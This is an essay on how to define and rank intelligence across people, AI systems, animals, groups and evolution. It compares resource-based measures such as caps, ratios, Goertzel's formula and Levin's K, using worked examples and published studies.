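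The problems would need to be chosen carefully, because problems that people invent may favour people. Generating them at random by computer requires a programming language, which brings back the difficulty of choosing a reference machine. The earlier tie between people and Q-learning is weak evidence here, because the people had so little practice.

Researchers could also measure how much learning one skill helps with learning another. Yudkowsky describes this as a question about the distance between fields. Someone who can drive a blue car needs no extra lessons to drive a red one, but a program that plays noughts and crosses is no closer to recognising cats. Suppose beginners need 100 hours to learn a skill, but only 60 if they have already learned an apparently unrelated one. A reduction that large across many unrelated pairs would point to a shared ability. If the time fell only between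 similar skills, that would point to specialised abilities. The experiment is easier with machines, because no adult human is a true beginner.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a testable prediction that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. Their main evidence is AlphaFold, a program that made dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structures. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show how a broader system with the same resources would have done. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialist if it develops specialised parts. This makes the prediction hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance whether such a system counts as one generalist or several specialists.

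## What has to be counted as a resource

A fair contest between a specialist and a generalist gives both the same resources, which requires deciding what counts as a resource. Legg and Hutter argue that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they apply to every system and the definition need not mention them. But if they can be avoided, someone might one day discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent.

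Their best-known example is a rat with human abilities. They would not call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. They object similarly to W. D. Smith's definition, which uses only problems that computers can solve reasonably quickly. If a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems too, those machines would surely be more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI, but they treat this efficiency as a quantity separate from intelligence. Their measure does favor agents that learn from few observations. Such an agent starts collecting rewards sooner, so it scores higher than a slow learner, even though the measure doesn't count either agent's computing time.

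### What the rat shows

Wang answers them in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He accepts that every theory leaves out details, but argues that a theory of intelligence can't leave out limited resources, because working with them is a defining feature of intelligence. AIXI, the ideal agent behind Legg and Hutter's measure, assumes unlimited resources. The hope is that we can judge real systems by how closely they approximate it. Wang objects that giving a limited system more resources does not necessarily make it more like an unlimited one.

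For example, a person looking for a lost key with unlimited time can search the house in any order, as long as they cover all of it. If they have only ten minutes, they have to decide where to look first and when to give up, and they would still have to make those decisions with ten minutes more. *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) concludes more generally that minor revisions of the traditional models of rationality cannot produce a model for systems that lack knowledge and resources.

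The rat example is only a minor problem for Wang's basic definition, which does not divide ability by brain size. Under that definition, a rat and a person who cope equally well with too little knowledge and time are both intelligent. The example is a bigger problem for his rule for comparing systems, which ranks the system that uses its resources more efficiently higher if everything else is equal. If brain tissue is a resource, that rule ranks the rat above the person.

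But our reaction to the rat depends on which resource it saves. If it learned calculus from one lecture while the person needed a whole term, most people would call the rat more intelligent. They would probably say the same if it solved a problem in a minute that took the person a day. The example shows only that brain mass does not count in the ordinary idea of intelligence, so time and experience may still count.

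The rest of Legg and Hutter's argument has a similar gap. Every system has limits, but those limits still matter in a comparison because they differ, just as all cars burn fuel but in different amounts. Legg and Hutter would treat efficiency separately from intelligence, and car buyers do consider fuel consumption separately from top speed. Wang could still call the vastly more powerful machine intelligent if it coped well with problems that exceeded its resources. His definition would exclude only a machine that could never run short of resources, and he would say that such a machine computes and has no need of intelligence.

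### Caps, ratios and shortage

A definition of intelligence can include resources as a cap, a ratio or a working condition. A cap gives every system the same allowance and compares what each achieves with it, as a timed exam does. A ratio divides a system's success by the resources it uses. Wang's definition makes insufficient resources a working condition. It requires a system to keep working sensibly when it does not have enough, without setting an amount or calculating a ratio.

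He contrasts this with an ordinary program that needs three seconds to solve a problem. A user who stops it after two seconds gets no answer, and waiting longer than three seconds doesn't improve the answer. An *anytime algorithm* keeps improving its answer until someone stops it. When a computer's disk is full, the user usually has to decide what to delete, so the computer has limited storage but doesn't manage the shortage itself. Wang says that most AI systems that do manage a shortage manage only one, such as a lack of memory, and treat everything else as plentiful. His condition is therefore more useful for deciding which systems qualify than for ranking them.

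In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser suggests defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". "Optimization power" is his term for Legg and Hutter's idea, an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences. He divides by resources because, if two agents have about the same power but one needs far more resources, the one that needs less seems to act more intelligently. Yudkowsky had earlier called this *efficient cross-domain optimization*, where "cross-domain" means that the agent must succeed in many different fields.

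Muehlhauser admits that this is imprecise. He suggests fixing a standard range of preferences and environments, and subtracting a penalty for resource use, as one step towards precision. The range could favour what people care about. For example, people care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about whether it succeeds in the solar system than inside a black hole.

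Yudkowsky measures a system's power by how rare equally good outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the system achieves, its power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This measure can compare systems with different goals, but a rare outcome can be easy to produce. Only two strings of 20 binary digits alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, so producing one takes 19 bits of power, although a child could do it. Yudkowsky replies that the task looks easy only because we see the pattern at once, and that it would be very hard for someone who had to guess blindly.

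Dividing these bits by resources can also hide large differences between systems. Suppose one system achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion steps. But blind guessing would need about 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, attempts to match the first system, and about 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, to match the second. If each guess takes one step, guessing needs only about 1.1 times as many steps as the first system, but about 600 billion times as many as the second.

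Yudkowsky himself raised these two systems as an example and accepted that they might not be equally well designed. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and had argued for describing how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was mainly meant to tell people to pay attention to resources. He thought he might have to settle for a partial order based on performance with the same resources, which amounts to using a cap.

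### Goertzel's formula

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel worked out a ratio in more detail. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) aims to describe the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which is broad but partly specialised for particular goals and environments. His *pragmatic general intelligence* is a weighted average of success like Legg and Hutter's, except that the user chooses the weights for environments and goals. Each goal is also judged over a time span that suits it, which is shorter for a chess move than for a career.

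*Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* adds the cost. As *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents it, each combination of environment, goal and time span contributes

weight × expected success × average of (1/Q)

where Q is the amount of resources the agent uses. The total score is the sum of these contributions.

Averaging 1/Q can produce the opposite ranking from dividing by the average of Q. Suppose two robots succeed equally often. The steady robot always uses 10 units, so its average of 1/Q is 0.1. The erratic robot uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units the other half, so its average is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505. The erratic robot scores about five times as high, although it uses about five times as much on average. Dividing by average use would give 0.1 for the steady robot and about 0.02 for the erratic one.

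For simplicity, Goertzel combines time, memory, energy and everything else into one number, Q, so his method has the earlier problem of adding joules to hours. He also suggests avoiding this by making low use of time, of memory and of energy separate aims alongside success. This gives a partial order like Bennett's, with resource use added.

Some researchers include efficiency in their measures of intelligence to encourage methods that do not depend on unlimited data and computation. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), for example, proposes the g-index, a score that explicitly rewards efficiency for this reason. That is a good reason to publish such a score, but it does not establish what intelligence is.

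### Three learners and a thermostat

The choice between these approaches can change which system ranks first. In the hypothetical example below, success is the share of a broad set of tasks that each system completes after training. The cap allows 100 trials and 1,000 joules.

| System | Final success | Trials used | Joules used | Success within the cap | Percentage points per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
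| A | 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.09 |
| B | 95% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.000095 |
| C | 60% | 10 | 10 | 60% | 6 |

Ranking by final success gives the order B, A, C. Ranking by success per joule gives C, A, B, and applying the cap gives A, C, B, so each system comes first once. Goertzel's partial order leaves all three unranked, because a system that succeeds more often also uses more resources. Wang's condition does not rank them either until we know how they behave when their supplies run short.

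The ranking under a cap depends on the size of the cap. B comes first again if the cap is 10,000 trials and a million joules, but at 10 trials and 10 joules C comes first unless A has already reached 60 per cent by then. Ranking under a cap also requires each system's score partway through its training, which cannot be worked out from the final scores. The table assumes that B has reached 20 per cent and that C would gain nothing from more practice.

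A worse problem with a ratio is that a system can come first while completing almost none of the tasks. A device like a thermostat that completes 1 per cent of them using a millionth of a joule would earn a million percentage points per joule, over 160,000 times as many as C.

Ratios work well for outputs that add up. Ten small furnaces that each make a tonne of steel can replace one that makes ten tonnes. Success at a wide range of tasks does not add up this way, but the ratio treats it as if it did. A million thermostats still complete only the same 1 per cent of the tasks as one, because each copy can do only what the others do.

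The simplest fix is to require a minimum level of success before comparing resource use. If systems must complete at least half the tasks, the thermostat is excluded and the order is C, A, B. If the minimum is 80 per cent, only A and B remain, and A comes first. Muehlhauser's argument supports this approach better than it supports a ratio. His two agents have about the same power, so his example shows only that resource use should decide the order of systems that perform about equally well.

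Another repair is to subtract a penalty for energy use, as Muehlhauser's footnote suggests. With a penalty of 0.01 points per joule, A scores 80, C 59.9, the thermostat 1 and B −9,905. B would come first if the penalty were below about 0.000005 points per joule, C if it were above about 0.03, and A in between. The thermostat now comes first only if the penalty is large enough for C's extra 10 joules to outweigh the additional 59 per cent of the tasks that C completes.

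Goertzel also measures *breadth*, using entropy to show how evenly a system's efficiency is spread over different contexts. A thermostat that works in only one context has a breadth of zero, while a system that is equally efficient in four equally weighted contexts has a breadth of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Requiring breadth would exclude an ordinary thermostat but still admit a device that did almost nothing in every context, using very few resources. Wang's definition excludes the thermostat because it never learns from experience.

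A minimum level of success is therefore the most direct way to exclude the thermostat. A cap on resources also keeps it from winning, because it still completes only 1 per cent of the tasks. Somebody has to choose a number for either method, but that number is at least easy to explain to anyone who uses the ranking. A rule for converting joules, hours and examples into a single unit is much harder to justify.

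### People and machines, one resource at a time

People and AI systems use such different resources that adding them into a single total would hide most of what matters. Comparing one resource at a time is more informative.

The clearest human advantage over language models seems to be needing less data. Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, note that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so that is roughly 11.7 trillion words, or at least 117,000 times as many as a child needs. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The companies with the strongest models mostly do not publish such figures.

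However, the child learned one or two languages, while the model also learned chemistry, case law and computer code. The child also received much more than words. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 20 megabytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in all. At about four bytes a token, Llama's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by that count the child used over 15 times as much data as the model.

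LeCun's count overstates the child's experience, and so favors the machine, because most of what a child sees is repetitive. By Chollet's definition, only new and relevant information counts as experience, so an hour of looking at the same wall adds very little. Blind children also learn to talk without visual data. Counting only words probably exaggerates the human advantage at learning in general, but the advantage at learning language is still very large.

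The energy comparison depends on whether we count training. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At full power, the chips would use about 21,600 megawatt-hours, about what 6,000 brains use in 20 years, not counting cooling and other equipment.

Once trained, a machine can use less energy than a person on an ordinary question that takes the person several minutes to answer. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and a whole human body, at about 100 watts, uses it in about 9 seconds. Tasks that keep a model working for hours can use far more energy than a typical prompt.

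A company also trains a model once and can then copy it easily, while every child has to learn from the beginning. Spreading Llama's training energy over 90 billion prompts would add 0.24 watt-hours to each, doubling Google's figure. Spreading it over only 90 million would add 240 watt-hours to each, and the brain would be far more efficient. A model's efficiency therefore depends partly on how many people use it, which has nothing to do with how well it learns.

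Counting practice time in games used to favour people just as clearly. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues gave a program about 38 days' worth of play on each of 49 Atari video games. The professional tester used for comparison had about two hours of practice on each, so the program had roughly 450 times as much. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues gave their program, EfficientZero, only two hours of play on each of 26 games. Its median result was 109 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human score is 100.

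EfficientZero needed less practice partly because it learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead, which takes more computation for each move. It was hundreds of times as efficient as the earlier program in hours played, but the improvement would be smaller, or even disappear, if we counted computing steps instead.

Counting calendar time can rank learners differently from counting practice time. OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2, had accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months by the time it beat the world champions in 2019, because many copies of the game ran at once. That is far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, but a person who started Dota when the program did would have been much further from the world title ten months later.

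Human help is easier to overlook. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes ranking systems that perform competitively on varied tasks by how few settings people have to choose for them. These settings include the type of network, how fast it learns and when training should stop. According to Kriuk, a typical project involves at least fifty such choices and sometimes several hundred. Writing a prompt or choosing what a model should look up also counts, so large models still need human work, but at a different stage.

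The number of settings is only a rough guide to the effort behind them. Q-learning had two main settings in its earlier contest with people, but choosing them took far more play than the contest did. Children need human help too, since parents and teachers decide what to show them, in what order and when to move on. If engineers' time counts as a resource for a machine, teachers' time should count as one for a pupil.

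### Whether people owe evolution's costs

People in these comparisons also start with brains that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A critic of the data comparison can argue that a model's training replaces both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair. If we count the attempts that led to a trained network, we should also count the animals that lived and died before a brain evolved that could learn language from 100 million words.

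The argument is right that a newborn is not a blank system, but counting all the resources evolution used towards each person's total has odd results. Those resources helped produce every human and, for the older parts of the brain, every mammal. We could count the full amount for each person or divide it among everyone who has benefited, and the two answers differ by a factor of billions. Evolved brains also designed the chips, wrote the programs and produced the training text for AI systems, so if evolution's resources count for people, they should count for AI systems too.

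Adding the same large amount to both sides of a comparison can hide a real difference. In the energy comparison, the person's brain used 3.5 megawatt-hours and the model's training used 21,600. If we added a billion megawatt-hours to each for evolution, the totals would differ by about 0.002 per cent, and their ratio would be almost useless for judging either learner.

A better approach is to count what a system has when it starts, as Chollet's formula does, regardless of the resources used to produce it. Evolution may have used enormous resources, but people can inherit only a limited amount of information through their genes. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, each of which can carry at most 2 bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The trained weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in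 their usual format, over a thousand times as much.

An experiment with a video game gives some idea of how much people rely on what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game with ladders, dangerous objects and a key. They also made versions that worked the same way but looked different. Some replaced familiar pictures with plain blocks, so players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key. Others made objects hard to tell from the background, or gave things of the same kind different appearances.

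People finished the original game in about two minutes. When the researchers hid all these cues together, players took more than 20 minutes, even though the winning moves had not changed. In a simpler comparison, new textures alone doubled the time people needed, but a learning program took about as long with either version because it started with no information about what a ladder looks like.

General expectations, such as that the screen contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what particular objects were for. These expectations resemble the core knowledge on Chollet's list. In a version of the game without the cues they rely on, people were less than a tenth as fast as in the original.

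Dubey and colleagues could not tell how much of this knowledge comes from evolution, because the players were adults who had spent years among real objects and had probably played other games. Even in the hardest version, the players knew that they were playing a game and that it had a goal, so a person without priors would not necessarily finish in the same 20 minutes. Researchers can still use the method to compare how fast people and machines learn, because hiding the familiar cues removes part of the human head start without anyone having to estimate how much evolution contributed.

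## How animals, groups and evolution come out

To count what a system uses or what it knows at the start, we first have to decide where the system ends. Suppose the food at a restaurant gets better. If the cook took a course, the cook has learned. If the manager replaced a bad cook after a month of complaints, neither cook has changed, but the restaurant has adapted, because its own experience led it to serve better dinners. And if the bad restaurants in a town close while the good ones survive, the average dinner improves even though no cook or restaurant has learned anything.

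Wang would accept the restaurant as a system. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he argues that we can analyse an institute or even a country as an information system with its own goals, actions and knowledge. Some of its behaviour is fixed, like an animal's instinct, and it learns the rest. Its behaviour also depends on how its members interact, so it is often not the sum or average of what they do.

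According to *Cognition spaces* (2026), some researchers fear that a permissive definition will end up covering anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings. Researchers in *diverse intelligence*, which studies problem solving in everything from cells to swarms and machines, treat what qualifies as an experimental question. They apply the tools of behavioural science to an unfamiliar system and see whether this has practical advantages. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, add that the answer depends on the observer. One biologist may find it useful to treat 80 ants as 80 insects, while another may treat them as one colony. A ranking therefore has to state in advance the boundaries of the systems it compares.

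### Animals that beat people

An animal has clear boundaries, but it is hard to test fairly. Legg and Hutter warn that tests may suit human senses, movements and motives because people design them. An animal also has to work out the task from rewards, so its score partly depends on how quickly it does that.

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students. They briefly showed five numerals on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares, which had to be touched in the order of the numerals underneath. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts on average. Ayumu got about 80 per cent right whether the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds or 210. The students did about as well at 650 milliseconds but dropped to about 40 per cent at 210,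 which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen.

Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the task and found that they could match Ayumu. Cook and Wilson reached a similar result in *Do chimpanzees have better spatial working memory than humans?* (2010). Inoue and Matsuzawa had also compared their best young chimpanzee with an average of students. Their experiment shows that a chimpanzee can become very skilled at the task, but it does not show that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Ayumu must have adapted to reach that level, since no chimpanzee is born knowing numerals, but the experiment did not compare how much practice each species needs.

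A pigeon experiment based on the Monty Hall problem comes closer to measuring adaptation. In the problem, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. A host then opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the player switch to the remaining one. The first guess is right only a third of the time, so switching wins two times in three, but most people stay. In *Are birds smarter than mathematicians?* (2010), Herbranson and Schroeder gave pigeons a version with three lit keys and a reward of grain. The birds had 30 days of testing, while students played 200 rounds of a similar game. A player who switches in a share *s* of the rounds can expect to win (1 + *s*)/3 of them, and the last two columns are calculated with this formula.

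| | Switched at the start | Switched at the end | Expected wins at the start | Expected wins at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 36% | 96% | 45% | 65% |
| Students | 57% | 66% | 52% | 55% |

The pigeons performed worse than the students at first but better by the end. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the odds, the birds changed their behaviour to match, so they had adapted and not simply acquired a fixed habit of switching. The pigeons would score higher than the students on Wang's rate of learning if we measured it from the first session to the last.

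Measuring improvement per round might not put the pigeons ahead of the students. The pigeons gained about 20 percentage points in expected wins and the students about 3, so the students learned more per round if the birds played more than about seven times as many rounds. People can also learn the answer from a short explanation, which no pigeon can follow. The birds' learning also depended on details of the procedure. Stagner, Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall (2013), in *The Monty Hall dilemma in pigeons*, found that pigeons learned to switch more readily when their first choice took 20 pecks instead of one.

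Bumblebees can solve some problems much faster. *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own* (Garcia de Jesús, 2026) reports that bees with no training worked out how to use a ball like a ladder to reach sugar in a flower above them. By Chollet's definition, this is impressive if the bees had little relevant experience and few relevant priors. But *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona et al., 2022) found that bumblebees roll balls around even without a reward, so the bees may have had more relevant experience or priors than it seems.

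These results show that people do not come first on every task, even among tasks people devised, but they do not show that any animal ranks above people in general.

### Ants and people with the same load

Groups are harder to compare with individuals because the two usually face different problems. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends puzzles that researchers can build at any size and that matter to the animals at every size. Moving a load is a good choice because longhorn crazy ants carry small pieces of food alone and large ones together, and people also move loads alone or together.

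Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, built such a puzzle. Solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. The ants mistook the load for food and tried to carry it to their nest. The human volunteers pulled on handles that measured the force. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions.

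Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, gives these approximate success rates from the study:

| Who moved the load | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few succeeded |
| About 7 ants | Half succeeded eventually |
| About 80 ants | All succeeded eventually |
| One person | 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could not communicate | 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could talk | 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

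The rates for ants and people use different standards, so they can be used to compare group sizes within each species but not to compare the species. People did better on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does.

A simple rule explains most of the ants' improvement. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, and then tends to pull whichever way the load is already moving. In a small group, each newcomer jerks the load in a new direction, so the load often ends up in a dead end. Among 80 ants, no newcomer has much effect, so the load keeps its direction, which gives the group a short-term memory that no single ant has. The load then slides along a wall until it reaches an opening.

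The people who could not communicate also followed the majority, but it made them worse at the puzzle. Everyone else joined in pulling whichever way most of the first pullers chose. They tended to choose the most obvious move, perhaps because they expected the others to choose it, and in this puzzle the obvious moves are mostly wrong. Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing what to do, which brought them back to roughly the level of one person. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, they did about as well as their average member but not as well as their best.

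Whether the talking group counts as more intelligent than one person depends on whether we count people as a resource. If two people tried separate copies of the puzzle, each with a 60 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the talking group. Under a cap on working hours, separate individuals would do better than the group, at least on a puzzle that one person can solve.

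Later experiments with the same species suggest that larger groups help ants most when the task is hard. Popular Science reported in August 2026 that ant groups of nearly every size could solve easy mazes, but larger groups were far more efficient in difficult ones. The researchers warned against calling this a true "hive mind". Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that some ants clear small debris ahead of a moving load, on the side towards the nest, which shortens the delivery.

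These are good reasons to treat the colony as a system with a goal, but weaker evidence that it adapts, because the ants seem to apply the same rules in every maze. The group's direction over the last few seconds affects what it does next, but none of these results shows a colony solving a maze faster because it has solved it before. By Wang's distinction, much of the colony's success could be instinct.

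### A general factor for human groups

Spearman proposed that individuals have a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have one too. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. The factor also predicted how well a group would later play draughts against a computer.

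The group factor had a surprisingly weak correlation with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was more closely related to how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation. Ranking groups by this factor would therefore give a quite different order from ranking them by their members' intelligence.

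Other researchers disagree about both findings. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta concluded from three studies of their own that individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that taking turns had no effect. In *The structure of group task performance* (2017), Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and judged the support for a general factor weak. In the largest study on the other side, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined data from 1,356 groups and again found a single factor. They also found that the way a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' skill did.

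That dataset is large enough that the factor is hard to dismiss as an accident of one experiment, though Woolley's team collected much of the evidence for it. It is less certain how much the factor depends on the members' IQ. The factor measures skill, since each group did most tasks only once and nobody recorded how fast the groups improved.

### Slime moulds and the size of a goal

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no brain or nerves. It spreads out in search of food and links what it finds with a network of tubes. In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010), Tero and colleagues laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of Tokyo and nearby cities, and used light, which slime moulds avoid, to represent mountains and water. After about a day, the slime mould had built a network much like the region's railways. The slime mould's network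 was about 1.75 times as long as the shortest network connecting all the points, compared with 1.8 times for the railways. The railways were more reliable, since cutting one link at random would isolate part of the network about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for the slime mould.

This does not make a slime mould as intelligent as a railway company, whose engineers also had to deal with passengers, timetables and landowners. The slime mould adjusts its network to where the food is by one fixed rule, in which tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and the others shrink away. Tero and colleagues reproduced its results with a short mathematical model.

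Some evidence suggests that slime moulds learn. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, made them cross a bridge containing bitter but harmless quinine or caffeine to reach food. They hesitated at first, crossed normally after several days, and hesitated again after two days without the substance. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that a 2021 review found that experiments on *associative* learning in single-celled organisms, including slime moulds, had clear limits and sometimes failed to replicate. Associative learning means connecting one event with another, as a dog connects a bell with food. The bridge experiment tested habituation, which is simpler, so the criticism does not apply to it directly.

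Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has proposed comparing such different systems by the size of their goals. He starts from a definition of intelligence, attributed to the psychologist William James, as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. Body tissues can meet this definition. A tube in a newt's kidney normally has a wall of eight to ten cells, but when researchers made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the same tube.

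A system's *cognitive light cone* is the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, which Levin wrote with Giovanni Pezzulo, gives the example of a bacterium that tracks the sugar around it. A person can buy sugar for a cake, or work to stabilise food prices over the next century, beyond their own lifetime. Cells acting together can also pursue larger goals than any one of them could alone, such as rebuilding a salamander's lost limb.

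The cone has several dimensions, so it gives only a partial order. Pezzulo and Levin say that a honeybee may pursue goals over a large area but only a short time. A squirrel that buries nuts in a small wood for the winter covers a smaller area but a longer time, so neither cone contains the other. Cones are also hard to measure. If the squirrel stores nuts by instinct without expecting winter, we could credit it with a goal months away or with no goal beyond burying the nut.

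It is also unclear whether a system must achieve a goal for that goal to count. Pezzulo and Levin describe the goals a system can represent and pursue, whereas Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the goals it can reliably achieve. A person who campaigns for stable food prices and fails has a huge cone on the first description but not on the second. The second would fit a ranking by competence better, and it would give people much smaller cones.

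### Counting the search that a system avoids

Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a numerical measure. They treat solving a problem as a search through possible moves, and compare what the search costs a system with what it would cost to move at random:

K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the system's search)

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means its search uses a tenth as much of the resource being measured. That resource can be time, energy or anything else, as long as it is the same for the system's search and the random search it is compared with.

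One of their two cases is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate the time for blind search as the distance squared divided by the rate at which a wandering cell spreads out, which is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The middle value gives 10,000/35, or about 286 minutes (roughly 17,000 seconds). They put the amoeba's actual time at about 100 seconds. Blind search therefore takes about 170 times as long, and K, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is about 2.2.

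Another standard formula for random movement halves the time for blind search, which lowers K only slightly, to 1.9. The amoeba's own time is more doubtful. These cells usually crawl at around 10 micrometres a minute, so 600 seconds seems more realistic than 100. K would then be about 1.5, and the amoeba would still be nearly 30 times as fast as a random walk.

Their other case depends much more on how we imagine blind search. Barium, which blocks channels in the cell membrane, destroys the heads of most flatworms within three days. By day 37, the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 of the worms' 138,026 known gene sequences are either more or less active in the new heads than in ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing exactly ten of the 2,700, which can be chosen in about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination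 every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives a K of about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline conservative, but nobody has shown that the worms need ten genes or that only one combination works. The table shows the same calculation with other assumptions.

| What blind search has to find | K |
|---|---|
| The right 3 of 2,700 genes | 3 |
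| The right 5 of 2,700 genes | 9 |
| The right 10 of 2,700 genes (the published case) | 21 |
| The right 10 of 138,026 sequences | 38 |

If a million different sets of ten genes would each work, the published figure falls from 21 to 15, even though the worm does the same thing in the same 37 days. Chis-Ciure and Levin recognise the general problem, writing that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. They see it as an advantage that the measure forces researchers to state their assumptions.

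The problem disappears when two systems face exactly the same search, because the blind-search baseline cancels out when we subtract one K from the other. If another strain of flatworm took 74 days, its K would be lower by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3, in every row of the table. K therefore works well for comparing two flatworms, but we cannot conclude from K values of 21 and 2 that flatworms are more intelligent than amoebas.

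A high K also does not require learning. Someone with a ten-digit code on a slip of paper opens the lock on the first try, while blind search would take around ten billion tries, which gives a K of about 10. Like Yudkowsky's measure in bits, K measures how unlikely success would be by luck, regardless of how the success came about. The amoeba inherited its ability to follow the signal, so Wang would call it instinct. The flatworms' tolerance is a better example of adaptation, because their ancestors had presumably never had to regrow a head in barium. The tolerance does not last, though, and after 30 days in fresh water a new dose destroys the head within a day.

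### Evolution as a learner

Evolution has the widest range of any candidate, having produced wings, eyes, immune systems and brains that do mathematics, but it is extremely slow. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski report that one population began to use the citrate after about 31,500 generations, or some 13 years. The other eleven had not, although each had gone through billions of mutations.

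Evolution would rank first by range, but close to last by speed or by lives lost. Wang counts only changes within one system's lifetime, which excludes evolution only if each organism is a separate system. If we treat the whole lineage as the system, its changes happen within a lifetime of nearly four billion years. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry also dispute that evolution is blind to past experience. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), they argue that past selection affects which new variations tend to appear, so a lineage can become better at producing useful ones. If they are right, evolution and learning differ less than Wang suggests, though nothing in a lineage works out what to try next.

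In Chollet's terms, one could treat the lineage as the learning system and each organism as a program it produces. The lineage would then score poorly because it uses so much experience, and the organism would get credit only for what it learns during its life. The same question of where to draw the system's boundary arises when critics count the resources evolution used against humans.

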